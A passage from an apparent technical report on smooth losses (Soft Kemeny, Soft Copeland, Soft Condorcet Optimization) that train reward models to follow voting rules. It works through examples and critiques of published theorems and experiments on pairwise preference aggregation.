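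The remaining option is to stop requiring one reward per response. A network that reads two responses together can output a margin for each pair without storing thousands of numbers. These margins can agree with every majority preference, including those that form a cycle. Reinforcement learning then has no single reward to maximise, so the developer needs another definition of the best response, or of the best mix of responses.

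## Smoothing the Kemeny count of disagreements

The most direct way to train on the Kemeny count is to replace the 0 or 1 that each comparison adds with a logistic function of the margin, which falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the margin rises. Gradient descent can then follow the slope, but the minimum does not always give the Kemeny ranking. How close the resulting ranking is to Kemeny's depends mostly on how large the rewards can grow.

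### The sigmoid loss

Let $m$ be the margin of the response that the voter chose over the one that the voter rejected. The loss for one comparison is

$$\ell_\tau(m) = \sigma(-m/\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely the curve approximates the step. At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. At a temperature of 0.1, the losses at those margins are within a few billionths of 0 and 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the total loss approaches the number of disagreements if no two rewards are equal.

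Because $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, opposing votes on the same pair partly cancel. If the vote is 3 to 2 and the majority's choice leads by $m$, the five losses add up to $2 + \sigma(-m/\tau)$. For the five-voter profile, where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the total is

$$4 + \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{r(B)-r(A)}{\tau}\right) + \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{r(C)-r(A)}{\tau}\right) + 5\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{r(C)-r(B)}{\tau}\right).$$

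As in the exact count, 4 disagreements are unavoidable. The other terms are a smooth version of the net votes of the overridden majorities.

The slope of the loss for one comparison is

$$\ell_\tau'(m) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\sigma(m/\tau)\,\sigma(-m/\tau).$$

For each pair, the gradient of the smoothed disagreement is largest in magnitude at a tie, where it equals $-1/(4\tau)$, and it shrinks toward zero equally fast on both sides. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks toward zero only when the pair is ordered correctly.

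### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues call their version of this method Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO). They give every candidate a rating between 0 and 100, starting at 50. At each step, they draw a small batch of votes, update the ratings by gradient descent on the sigmoid loss, and clip any rating that leaves the range. A vote can rank all or only some of the candidates.

The bounds are necessary because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. Suppose $c$ is a Condorcet winner. Its rating appears only in the terms $N(c,b)\,\sigma((r(b)-r(c))/\tau)$, where $N(c,b)$, the net votes of $c$ against $b$, is positive for every rival $b$. Raising $r(c)$ lowers all of these terms, so the loss keeps falling. Within the bounds, the Condorcet winner therefore has a rating of 100 at the minimum. This is the main theorem of Lanctot and colleagues, who add that other candidates may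 share the top rating.

In the five-voter profile, the minimum puts A at the upper bound and C at the lower one. B is rated below A if the allowed range is wider than about 2.9 times the temperature, and shares the top rating with A if the range is narrower. With a range of 100 and a temperature of 1, B is therefore rated below A.

The proof raises one rating while holding the others fixed. This is generally impossible with a reward model, because its parameters affect the rewards of many responses at once. The theorem therefore covers a list of candidates whose ratings can be set independently and does not carry over to reward models.

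Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on the same five-voter profile, under different names, and gradient descent found the order A, B, C. With a learning rate of 0.1, this took 115 steps at a temperature of 1 and 28 steps at a temperature of 0.5. Halving the temperature doubles the slopes and halves the distance the ratings have to move, so the number of steps falls to about a quarter.

The order is wrong for most of those steps. While all ratings are equal, every comparison has the same slope, so each rating moves in proportion to the candidate's total net votes against its rivals. These totals are 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C, which gives the Borda order of B, A, C. A overtakes B only once B's lead over C is so large that the slope for that pair has faded. On this profile, a run at a temperature of 1 that stopped after 50 steps would have returned the Borda ranking.

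The sigmoid loss is not convex, so gradient descent may also stop in a local minimum. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried sigmoidal programming, which searches for the global minimum. It treats each difference between two ratings as a variable and adds constraints that keep the differences consistent. A branch-and-bound algorithm then divides the possible values into regions, calculates how low the loss could be in each, and discards regions that cannot contain the minimum. The search can take exponential time and was numerically unstable. With five candidates, it ranked the Condorcet winner first in only 66% of the elections that had one, and Lanctot and colleagues did not use it for larger elections.

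### Results on real elections

Lanctot and colleagues ran gradient descent on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, a public collection of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. They could calculate the exact Kemeny ranking for the 865 profiles with at most ten candidates.

| Candidates | Elections | Condorcet winner ranked first, if there is one | Pairs ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking |
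|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 126 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 162 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 135 | 100% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 109 | 99% | 4.3% |
| 7 | 92 | 97% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 73 | 96% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 88 | 94% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 80 | 97% | 2.3% |
| 11 to 20 | 1,721 | 99% | |
| 21 to 50 | 1,465 | 98% | |
| 51 to 100 | 567 | 92% | |
| 101 to 200 | 2,989 | 99% | |
| 201 to 500 | 4,540 | 98% | |
| More than 500 | 533 | 56% | |

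Six candidates form 15 pairs, so an average difference of 4.3% is about two thirds of a pair per election. These are good approximations, but the theorem guarantees that a Condorcet winner has the top rating at the minimum. Apart from ties at the top, gradient descent therefore failed to reach the minimum whenever a Condorcet winner was missed. The largest elections averaged about 2,190 candidates and 50 votes, and 100,000 steps were often not enough for them.

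Simpler methods have stronger guarantees for a plain list of candidates. Finding the exact Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but Phung and Hamel (2026) note in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* that sorting by Copeland score gives at most four times the minimum number of disagreements. This sort also ranks a Condorcet winner first. Gradient descent on the sigmoid loss has no such bound, so I expect it to be most useful where the simpler methods work poorly, which is when votes are sparse or a trained model has to produce the scores.

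### The Fenchel-Young variant

Lanctot and colleagues also tried smoothing the ranking as a whole with a perturbed optimiser, which makes a discrete procedure such as sorting smooth by adding random noise to its input. They add independent noise to every rating, sort the candidates and record each one's position. A single sorted list changes in jumps, but a candidate's average position over many draws changes smoothly, because a slightly higher rating slightly raises its chance of overtaking a rival.

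The matching loss is a Fenchel-Young loss. Its gradient for each candidate is the difference between the candidate's average position under noise and its position in the vote. One noisy sort gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient. The loss is also convex, so gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps converges to the global minimum.

On the five-voter profile, that minimum ranks B first, ahead of the Condorcet winner A. Lanctot and colleagues explain that this gradient weights mistakes by the number of places a candidate is out of position. Their choice of noise allows a more exact explanation. They use Gumbel noise, and the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution. With noise of scale $\varepsilon$, the expected number of rivals ranked above $a$ is therefore

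$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(b) - r(a)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

At the minimum, this equals the average number of rivals that the voters rank above $a$. This equality is the balance condition of the Bradley-Terry fit with temperature $\varepsilon$. This variant has the same gradient as the Bradley-Terry loss up to a constant factor, so it also returns the Borda order.

This equivalence matters for the largest experiment, which used 31,049 games of the seven-player board game Diplomacy among 52,958 people. Lanctot and colleagues fitted ratings to most of the games and predicted the order of the players in 3,000 others. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so random guessing gets 10.5 wrong on average. The sigmoid loss averaged 8.10 errors and the Fenchel-Young loss 8.05, while the Copeland rule and Elo, the rating system used in chess, both averaged 8.34. But Elo is also a Bradley-Terry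 model, so the gap between it and the Fenchel-Young loss probably comes from how the ratings were fitted. The figures for the two smooth losses are also the lowest points on test-error curves that later rose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the Kemeny objective caused the improvement.

A later application shows that the ratings can be hard to interpret. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used SCO to rank 16 search algorithms, treating each of more than 400 games as a ballot. On average over five runs, their new algorithms outranked every established one in more than half of the games. Yet all ratings fell between about 490 and 512 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Li and colleagues attribute this to the logistic objective, but minimising that objective would give a rating of 1,000 to an algorithm with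 a majority over every rival. More likely, the optimiser stopped close to its starting point.

### From ratings to reward models

A reward model has to score candidates that nobody has ranked. Valle, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology*, trained a small network for a similar task in image processing. The candidates were colours, and the three voters were fixed orderings that each compare a different channel first (red, green or blue). They trained the network, which had one hidden layer of 64 units, with the sigmoid loss at a temperature of 1 on 102,400 colour values from 100 images. The loss was similar on another 100 images, so the network generalised to new colours. They did not measure how far its ranking was from the exact Kemeny ranking, which would be very hard to compute for so many candidates.

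An and colleagues propose the same loss for reward models under the name Soft Kemeny, and in their synthetic tests it came closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. They prove two theorems about what happens as the temperature falls:

- Theorem 3 fixes the reward model and assumes that it almost never gives both responses in a comparison the same reward. The average loss then approaches the share of comparisons on which the model disagrees with the voters.
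- Theorem 4 takes the best parameters at each of a series of temperatures that approach zero. If these parameters have a limit point, the reward model at that point has the fewest disagreements of any ranking the model can express.

Theorem 3 is straightforward. Developers need Theorem 4, because it concerns the result of training, but its conditions are demanding. It assumes that a best set of parameters exists at each temperature, that these sets have a limit point, and that this point has no ties.

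The first assumption fails on the five-voter profile when rewards are unbounded. The loss is above 4 for any finite rewards and approaches 4 only as the gaps between A, B and C grow without bound. No reward model is therefore best at any temperature, so the limit in the theorem is undefined.

If rewards are unbounded, the network can also scale its outputs to undo any temperature the developer chooses. Multiplying all rewards by $k$ has the same effect on the loss as dividing the temperature by $k$.

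Bounding the rewards solves both problems in this example. If the rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the minimum at low temperatures has A at 1, B at about $0.5 + 0.8\tau$ and C at 0. As $\tau$ goes to 0, B's reward approaches 0.5, so the limit has no ties and gives the Kemeny ranking.

Bounds also make it possible to guarantee pairwise majority consistency at a fixed temperature. The following derivation is original. Suppose the majorities form a strict ranking, and the model can express it with neighbouring rewards at least $\delta$ apart. Let $S$ be the sum of the majorities' net votes over all pairs.

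1. With these rewards, the loss exceeds the sum of the minorities by at most $S e^{-\delta/\tau}$.
2. Rewards that tie or reverse any majority pay at least half of its net votes, so they exceed the sum of the minorities by at least ½.
3. If $S e^{-\delta/\tau}$ is below ½, the minimum must therefore follow every majority.

For the five-voter profile, $S$ is 7, so a gap of 2.7 temperatures is enough. For nine responses and 100 voters, $S$ is at most 3,600, which requires a gap of about 8.9 temperatures and a total range of about 71 temperatures. The guarantee holds only if training finds the global minimum.

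### Between the Borda and Kemeny orders

Developers often limit rewards with a penalty instead of a strict bound, for example by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$ to the loss. An and colleagues analyse only low temperatures, but the high-temperature limit is easy to work out with this penalty.

When the margins are small compared with the temperature, the logistic function is almost a straight line, $\sigma(x) \approx \frac12 + \frac{x}{4}$. The total loss then becomes

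$$\text{constant} - \frac{1}{4\tau} \sum_a r(a)\,N(a) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2,$$

where $N(a)$ is the sum of $a$'s net votes against all its rivals. Setting the slope for each reward to zero gives

$$r(a) = \frac{N(a)}{4\lambda\tau}.$$

If every pair receives the same number of votes, ranking by $N(a)$ is the same as ranking by average vote share. At high temperatures, the sigmoid loss therefore returns the Borda order, which is B, A, C for the five voters.

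Dividing the rewards by the temperature shows that the order depends only on the product $\lambda\tau^2$. The table gives the minimum for several values of this product.

| $\lambda\tau^2$ | $r(A)/\tau$ | $r(B)/\tau$ | $r(C)/\tau$ | Order | Smooth count of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.37 | −0.60 | B, A, C | 6.21 |
| 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −1.18 | A and B tied, then C | 5.38 |
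| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.61 | −1.91 | A, B, C | 4.75 |
| 0.02 | 3.16 | 0.52 | −3.68 | A, B, C | 4.14 |

The sigmoid loss covers a range of voting rules from Borda to Kemeny. A developer who uses it with a strong penalty may still get the Borda order. With strict bounds, the Condorcet winner has the top rating at every temperature, although other candidates may tie with it.

The penalty can also violate the third assumption of Theorem 4. If $\lambda$ stays fixed while the temperature falls, the order settles on A, B, C, but the rewards shrink towards zero. In the limit, all three rewards are tied, which the theorem excludes even though the order is correct at every low temperature.

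### Confidently wrong pairs barely move

An and colleagues point out that the gradient vanishes for pairs that the model orders correctly by a wide margin, where there is nothing left to correct. Their gradient formula is symmetric, so the gradient also vanishes for pairs that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin. At a temperature of 1 and a margin of −5, the sigmoid loss has a slope of −0.007, while the Bradley-Terry loss has a slope of −0.99. An and colleagues also prove that the gradient always pushes a pair in the voter's direction, but when the model is wrong by a wide margin, the push is too weak to change the model much.

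In the earlier example of a flat stretch, A's reward is fixed at 1 and C's at 0, while B's starts at 2 but should end between them. The sigmoid loss has a slope with respect to B's reward there, but that slope does not always help B's reward reach that range.

| Temperature | Slope of the total loss for B | Effect of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | B rises, away from the Kemeny order |
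| 0.5 | 0.03 | B falls slowly |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | B barely moves |
| 0.05 | 0.00000004 | B is stuck |

At the highest temperature, the unanimous vote for B over C still outweighs the narrow vote for A over B. At the lowest temperature, the gradient points in the right direction but is almost zero.

A common remedy for this trade-off is annealing, which starts training at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. Early on, the loss has useful gradients and the ranking is close to the Borda order. Later, the loss approaches the Kemeny count and can correct the ranking where the Borda order overrides narrow majorities. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no fast schedule is likely to find one for every profile.

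Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss first and then switching to the sigmoid loss would have a similar effect. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B only 0.31 above A, which is close enough to a tie for the sigmoid loss to have a useful slope. At a temperature of 0.5, the next training steps raise A and slightly lower B.

A network with unbounded rewards anneals by itself, because growing rewards have the same effect as a falling temperature. In DPO, the trained model usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so all its margins start at zero. With a sigmoid loss, training would therefore start in the Borda phase, and whether it leaves depends on how long it runs and how far the margins grow.

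### Sigmoid losses in language-model training

Lanctot and colleagues leave the training of language models to future work. Other researchers have already used sigmoid losses there, but to cope with wrong labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is constant. The sigmoid loss is one of these, with a constant of 1. If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, its average becomes

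$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon.$$

If fewer than half of the labels are randomly flipped, the noise only rescales the smoothed Kemeny loss and adds a constant, so the best reward model stays the same. The same noise changes the Bradley-Terry loss from $\ell(m)$ to $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$, where $m$ is the reward margin and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. The added term discourages large margins and can change which model is best.

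Nishimori and colleagues extend this result to biased errors, such as those of an annotator who favours one model's responses regardless of quality. Their method, SymPO, uses a symmetric loss in DPO, and they report that it improved language models despite noisy preference data. They also describe an earlier method, ROPO, which combines a sigmoid-based term with filtering of suspicious labels.

The flat slope on confidently wrong pairs is an advantage in this setting, because a label that strongly contradicts the model may well be a mistake. It seems less useful when the label reflects a real difference in values. The robustness proof also assumes that error rates do not depend on the responses, but in the five-voter profile the minority share is 40% on two pairs and zero on the third.

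Symmetry alone does not bring a loss closer to the Kemeny rule. Nishimori and colleagues' examples of symmetric losses include the unhinged loss, a straight line such as $1 - m$. With a quadratic penalty and evenly spread comparisons, this loss gives the Borda order at every scale. The calculation is the same as for the sigmoid loss at high temperatures.

They also state that minimising any loss that is consistent for a single pair produces rewards in the correct order. They assume that majorities agree with a true reward and that every pair can appear in the data, but that claim needs a further condition. The five-voter profile satisfies both assumptions if the true order is A, B, C, yet the Bradley-Terry loss, which is consistent for a single pair, ranks B first. The sigmoid loss gives the correct order on this profile if the rewards can grow large enough relative to the temperature and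 training runs long enough for A to overtake B.

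## Smoothing the Copeland count of wins

An and colleagues also propose Soft Copeland, a smooth loss for the Copeland rule. For an isolated pair, the size of the majority hardly affects the reward margin that minimises the loss, just as it does not affect how the rule counts a win. When several candidates share one set of rewards, however, minimising the loss does not generally return the Copeland winner.

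### The loss and its three parameters

Let $m$ be the margin of one response over another. Let $y$ be 1 if the voter preferred the first response and −1 if the voter preferred the second. The loss uses a score between −1 and 1,

$$s(m) = \tanh\!\left[\beta\left(\sigma(m/\tau) - \tfrac12\right)\right],$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The loss for one vote is

$$\ell(m, y) = -y\,s(m) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,m^2 .$$

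The temperature $\tau$ sets how large a margin must be to bring the logistic function close to 0 or 1. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the score levels off and sets its ceiling, $\tanh(\beta/2)$, which is 0.46 for $\beta = 1$, 0.96 for $\beta = 4$ and almost exactly 1 for $\beta = 10$. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, a margin of 0.5 scores 0.84 and a margin of 1 scores 0.98, so widening the lead further adds very little to the score.

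The last term penalizes large margins, with strength $\lambda$. Without it, the loss would have no minimum. The score never reaches its ceiling, so unless a pair is exactly tied, a larger margin in the majority's direction would always lower the average loss. An and colleagues note that weight decay, early stopping, or a penalty for drifting from the starting model can play the same role in practice.

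The table compares the best margins for an isolated pair under this loss and the Bradley-Terry loss, calculated for this report with $\tau = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Vote share of the first response | Best Bradley-Terry margin | Best Soft Copeland margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.37 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 1.42 |

Under Soft Copeland, a unanimous vote produces a margin only about twice as large as a 51% majority does.

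### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 of An and colleagues states that, for a single pair, the average loss has a finite minimum and the best margin has the sign of the majority, or is zero if the vote is tied. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the best margin grows without limit unless the vote is tied. The Bradley-Terry loss is also consistent for a single pair, but An and colleagues stress that this does not settle which voting rule it follows over many pairs.

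Theorem 2 is meant to connect the loss to the Copeland count. It defines a score for each candidate by averaging $s$ over its rivals:

$$C(a) = \text{average over rivals } b \text{ of } s\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

As $\beta$ grows, each $s$ becomes 1 if $a$ has the higher reward and −1 if it has the lower one. The score therefore approaches the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of rivals when all rivals are equally frequent. (The theorem also takes $\tau$ to zero, but the limit in $\beta$ is enough.)

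These wins come from comparing rewards and don't depend on the votes. The theorem fixes the reward model in advance, so it holds even for an untrained model. Any five rewards without ties give the top candidate four wins, the next three wins and one loss, and so on down to four losses. The Copeland rule instead counts wins in head-to-head votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also write it as wins minus losses, but the jump in their formula applies to vote shares rather than to the difference between two rewards, as in Theorem 2.

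Neither theorem shows that minimising the total loss over shared rewards produces the Copeland ranking, but An and colleagues claim in their abstract to establish that each of their losses is consistent with the corresponding voting rule.

An and colleagues also state a smaller result, which is incorrect, that a vote pushes the margin in the voter's direction whenever the margin is smaller than $\beta/(4\tau\lambda)$, which is 250 in the example above. Their proof compares the penalty with the score's slope at a tie, where it is steepest, but the slope at the actual margin can be far smaller. In the example, once the chosen response leads by more than 1.42, the penalty outweighs the vote and pulls the margin back. Theorem 1 also implies that the penalty must eventually outweigh the vote, because a unanimous pair could not have a finite best margin if every vote kept pushing it outwards. The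 mistake does not affect either theorem.

### Five candidates and thirteen voters

An example shows the difference between the loss and the Copeland rule. It is an original calculation, not a result from the paper. Thirteen voters rank five candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | E, A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, C, D, B, E |
| 2 | D, B, C, E, A |
| 3 | D, C, B, E, A |

E beats A by 9 net votes. A beats B, C and D by 3 each, B beats C by 3, and C beats D by 3. D beats B by 1, and B, C and D each beat E by 1, the smallest margin possible with 13 voters. Every candidate loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule picks A, which wins three contests, and puts E last, with one win.

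To find what the loss picks, suppose that all voters judge every pair. On each pair, opposing votes cancel in the first term of the loss, so the total is

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}} N(a,b)\, s\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) + \frac{13\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(r(a) - r(b)\big)^2,$$

where $N(a,b)$ is the net votes of $a$ against $b$, and each pair appears once. The margin of victory now multiplies the score. Levelling off limits how much a large difference in rewards can contribute, but does nothing to limit the influence of a large majority.

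As $\beta$ grows, smaller and smaller margins are enough to saturate the score, so the penalty becomes negligible. A majority that the ranking follows then contributes minus its net votes, and a majority that the ranking overrides contributes plus its net votes. The net votes over all ten contests add up to 28, so the total approaches

$$-28 + 2 \times (\text{net votes of the overridden majorities}).$$

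This is the Kemeny objective. The ranking E, A, B, C, D minimizes it here, overriding four majorities of 1 net vote each. Any ranking with A above E overrides E's majority of 9 net votes over A. A ranking with E above A and A above the other three overrides E's three narrow defeats and at least one majority in the cycle of B, C and D, for a total of at least 4. Moving B, C or D above A adds 3 net votes to that total and removes at most one.

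With a strong penalty, the score is almost linear, and the fit ranks candidates by total net votes, as it does with the sigmoid loss. This Borda order also puts E first.

| Candidate | Contests won among the voters | Wins minus losses among the voters | Total net votes | Wins minus losses in the saturated fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
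| D | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| E | 1 | −2 | 6 | 4 |

The last column contains the quantities in Theorem 2 before division by the number of rivals. The theorem holds exactly as stated, but E has four wins by its count and only one among the voters. Training from equal rewards would also favour E from the first step, because that step again puts the rewards in Borda order.

The choice of E is defensible because six of the thirteen voters rank it first and it loses three contests by a single vote each. But a developer who chose the Copeland rule knew that it ignores the size of the majorities.

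*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) contains an election with the same five-candidate pattern of majorities, but with a margin of 3 in every contest. The candidate in A's position is still the Copeland winner, and the saturated loss now picks that candidate too, because the order A, B, C, D, E overrides two majorities and E, A, B, C, D overrides four. The Borda order also puts A first, with 6 net votes against −6 for E. Soft Copeland therefore picks different winners in two elections that are identical under the Copeland rule.

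Applying the threshold to the votes before training fixes the problem. If each pair in the thirteen-voter example had only its majority label, all ten contests would count equally and the saturated loss would put A first. Nasipuri and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2025) with implementing the Copeland rule by weighting the Bradley-Terry loss with majority indicators.

### Almost the same loss as Soft Kemeny

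The Kemeny limit is not peculiar to this example. Apart from its penalty, Soft Copeland is close to a rescaled version of Soft Kemeny, the sigmoid loss that An and colleagues propose as a separate voting rule. When $\beta$ is large, the score changes only at margins that are small compared with the temperature, and there

$$-y\,s(m) \approx 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{y\,m}{2\tau/\beta}\right) - 1 .$$

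The right-hand side is twice Soft Kemeny at temperature $2\tau/\beta$, minus 1. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, that temperature is 0.2, and the two sides never differ by more than 0.01. When $\beta$ is small, $\tanh$ is nearly linear, and the score term becomes $\beta$ times Soft Kemeny at the original temperature, minus a constant.

Multiplying a loss by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change which rewards minimise it, as long as the penalty is rescaled to match. Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny therefore cover essentially the same range, from the Borda order under a strong penalty to the Kemeny ranking under a weak one. An and Du suggest that weighted sums of such losses could combine the strengths of different voting rules, but mixing these two would not do so, because both are versions of the Kemeny loss.

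The quadratic penalty makes a practical difference on pairs the model orders wrongly by a wide margin, where Soft Kemeny has almost no slope. At a temperature of 1 and a margin of −5, with $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the slope of the Soft Copeland score is even closer to zero than Soft Kemeny's. But the penalty contributes −0.05, which pulls the margin back towards a tie, where the votes have more influence. The penalty pulls equally hard on pairs already in the right order, which is why a strong penalty leads back to Borda.

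### The axioms credited to the loss

In a table of voting axioms, An and colleagues credit Soft Copeland with three guarantees: it ranks first any candidate that a majority ranks first, it respects unanimous preferences, and it selects the Condorcet winner. An and Du repeat these entries in their review. The original paper proves that the Soft Copeland loss treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Its only other proof about this loss is for the faulty claim about the direction of the gradient. The table is based on earlier papers and standard facts about the classical rules, and those facts carry over only if the loss implements the classical rule.

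Whether the loss satisfies the Condorcet guarantee depends on the strength of the penalty. In the five-voter profile, a strong penalty gives the Borda order, which ranks B above A even though A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of a majority. With that penalty, the loss fails both majority guarantees. In the saturated limit, the loss follows the Kemeny rule, which satisfies them.

Pareto optimality holds when rewards can vary freely and all voters rank every candidate. Suppose everyone prefers $a$ to $b$ but $b$ has the higher reward. Swapping their rewards lowers the first part of the loss, because $a$ has at least as many net votes as $b$ against every third candidate. The swap leaves the penalty unchanged. If their rewards are equal, raising $a$'s reward slightly and lowering $b$'s by the same amount also reduces the loss.

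The guarantee fails for linear rewards with a strong penalty. In the straight-line range, the score is about $km$ with $k = \beta/(4\tau)$, so the loss is

$$-k\,y\,m + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(y\,m - \frac{k}{\lambda}\right)^2 - \frac{k^2}{2\lambda},$$

which is a squared loss and therefore falls under the impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues. On their six-candidate profile, in the version with concrete numbers, the fit gives the first feature about eleven times the weight of the second. It then ranks $c$ above $c'$, against the unanimous preference of the voters, just as the Bradley-Terry fit does. Ge and colleagues' theorem does not cover the loss with a weak penalty, since it is no longer convex.

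The table is also inconsistent, because it lists Soft Kemeny as selecting the Condorcet winner but not a candidate that a majority ranks first. Such a candidate beats every rival by majority and is therefore the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner must also select that candidate. The confusion probably comes from the label PMC, which Ge and colleagues use for pairwise majority consistency and An and colleagues redefine as the Condorcet criterion.

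### Experiments with synthetic votes

An and colleagues tested Soft Copeland, Soft Kemeny and the Bradley-Terry loss on synthetic elections with 5, 7 or 9 alternatives. The reward model was just one free number per alternative, so any difference in results should come from the losses and how they were minimised. They generated random votes from four preference structures: ordinary utilities that put the alternatives in a clear order, nearly tied utilities, sharply separated utilities, and majority cycles. For each structure, they minimised the losses at each temperature in a grid, and for Soft Copeland also at several values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. They checked whether the top alternative was the Copeland winner and how many pairs the ranking ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking.

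The paper reports that Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but was sensitive to its settings in nearly tied cases. Soft Kemeny came consistently closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. Bradley-Terry missed the Copeland winner in the cyclic and nearly tied structures and stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in all four structures. The size of these differences is hard to judge because the paper presents the results in plots and prose, without a table of scores or error rates.

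In a second experiment, An and colleagues drew the votes from a mixture of hidden contexts, each with its own utilities, and varied the proportions of the mixture. A hidden context can stand for a type of annotator or a labelling instruction that the dataset does not record. Bradley-Terry often failed to pick the Condorcet winner, while Soft Copeland picked it when the winner's majorities were stable. Soft Kemeny always picked it and came closest to the Kemeny ranking.

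These results support the claim that the smooth losses can follow majorities better than Bradley-Terry does, but they are much weaker evidence that Soft Copeland implements the Copeland rule. Copeland and Kemeny both choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so only elections without one can distinguish the two rules. An and colleagues do not state how large the majorities in their cycles were. If those majorities were all equal, even tests on the cycles could not detect that the loss weights contests by net votes.

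The reported failure of Bradley-Terry on clearly ordered utilities is also surprising. Suppose that alternatives with higher utility always get a higher vote share against each rival, as in most models of noisy choice. If comparisons are evenly spread, they also have a higher Borda average. The Borda order, the majority order and the Kemeny ranking are then the same, and Bradley-Terry with free rewards should recover this order given enough votes. A large distance from the Kemeny ranking would have to come from something other than the voting rule, such as too few votes, incomplete optimisation or an unusual way of turning utilities into votes.

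A third experiment measured the slope of each loss at different margins. An and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry's gradient is concentrated near a margin of zero and decays rapidly beyond it. For individual votes, this is true only when the model agrees with the voter. The description fits Soft Copeland better. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the slope of its score is 2.5 at a tie and 0.002 at a margin of 2.

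None of the experiments trained a language model or a reward model that takes text as input. An and colleagues restrict their theory to minimisers with unlimited data, and state that they make no claim about whether a training algorithm reaches them. They say they did not study sampling noise, reward models that cannot express the right ranking, or interactions with the reinforcement learning step. They leave large collections of real annotations, random outcomes, and elections with several winners to future work.

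An and colleagues posted the paper on 25 January 2026. The review by An and Du repeats the paper's claim about Copeland without a new proof, though it lists as an open problem how to certify that trained voting rules satisfy axioms such as Condorcet consistency. Two papers from later in the year, by Hollender and Kraiczy and by Nasipuri and colleagues, study the same axioms but do not discuss Soft Copeland in their main reviews of related work.

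## Taking the majority vote before training

The sizes of the majorities still affect soft Copeland, whereas the Copeland rule counts wins regardless of their size. Developers can get closer to the Copeland rule by taking the majority vote on each pair of responses before training. They collect several votes per pair, replace them with one label for the response that most voters prefer, and fit the reward model to these labels with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The jump at a vote share of one half then occurs when the labels are made, so gradient descent doesn't have to differentiate through it.

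### Why majority verdicts give the Copeland order

When each candidate's reward can vary freely and comparisons are spread evenly across pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks candidates by their average vote share. The proof requires only that the two shares in each pair add up to 1, so it still holds when the shares are replaced by 1 for the majority winner and 0 for the loser. The fit then ranks candidates by the fraction of pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland order.

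The table shows the effect on the five-voter profile, where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A.

| Candidate | Average vote share | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

Training on the majority verdicts ranks A first, whereas training on the individual votes ranks B first. Starting from equal rewards, gradient descent on the verdicts reaches the new order in its first step, which raises A, leaves B unchanged and lowers C. With small steps, the order never changes afterwards, because whenever two rewards get close, the candidate with more wins gets the stronger upward push. With the sigmoid loss, training on this profile starts in the Borda order and has to move away from it later.

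The rewards never settle, though. A's average predicted share would have to equal 1, which no finite margins can achieve, so the rewards keep drifting apart, ever more slowly. This happens whenever the verdicts form a strict ranking, and more generally whenever there is a Condorcet winner. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$ stops the drift. The balance condition becomes

$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(a) - r(z)\big) + \lambda\, r(a) = \text{wins of } a + \tfrac12 ,$$

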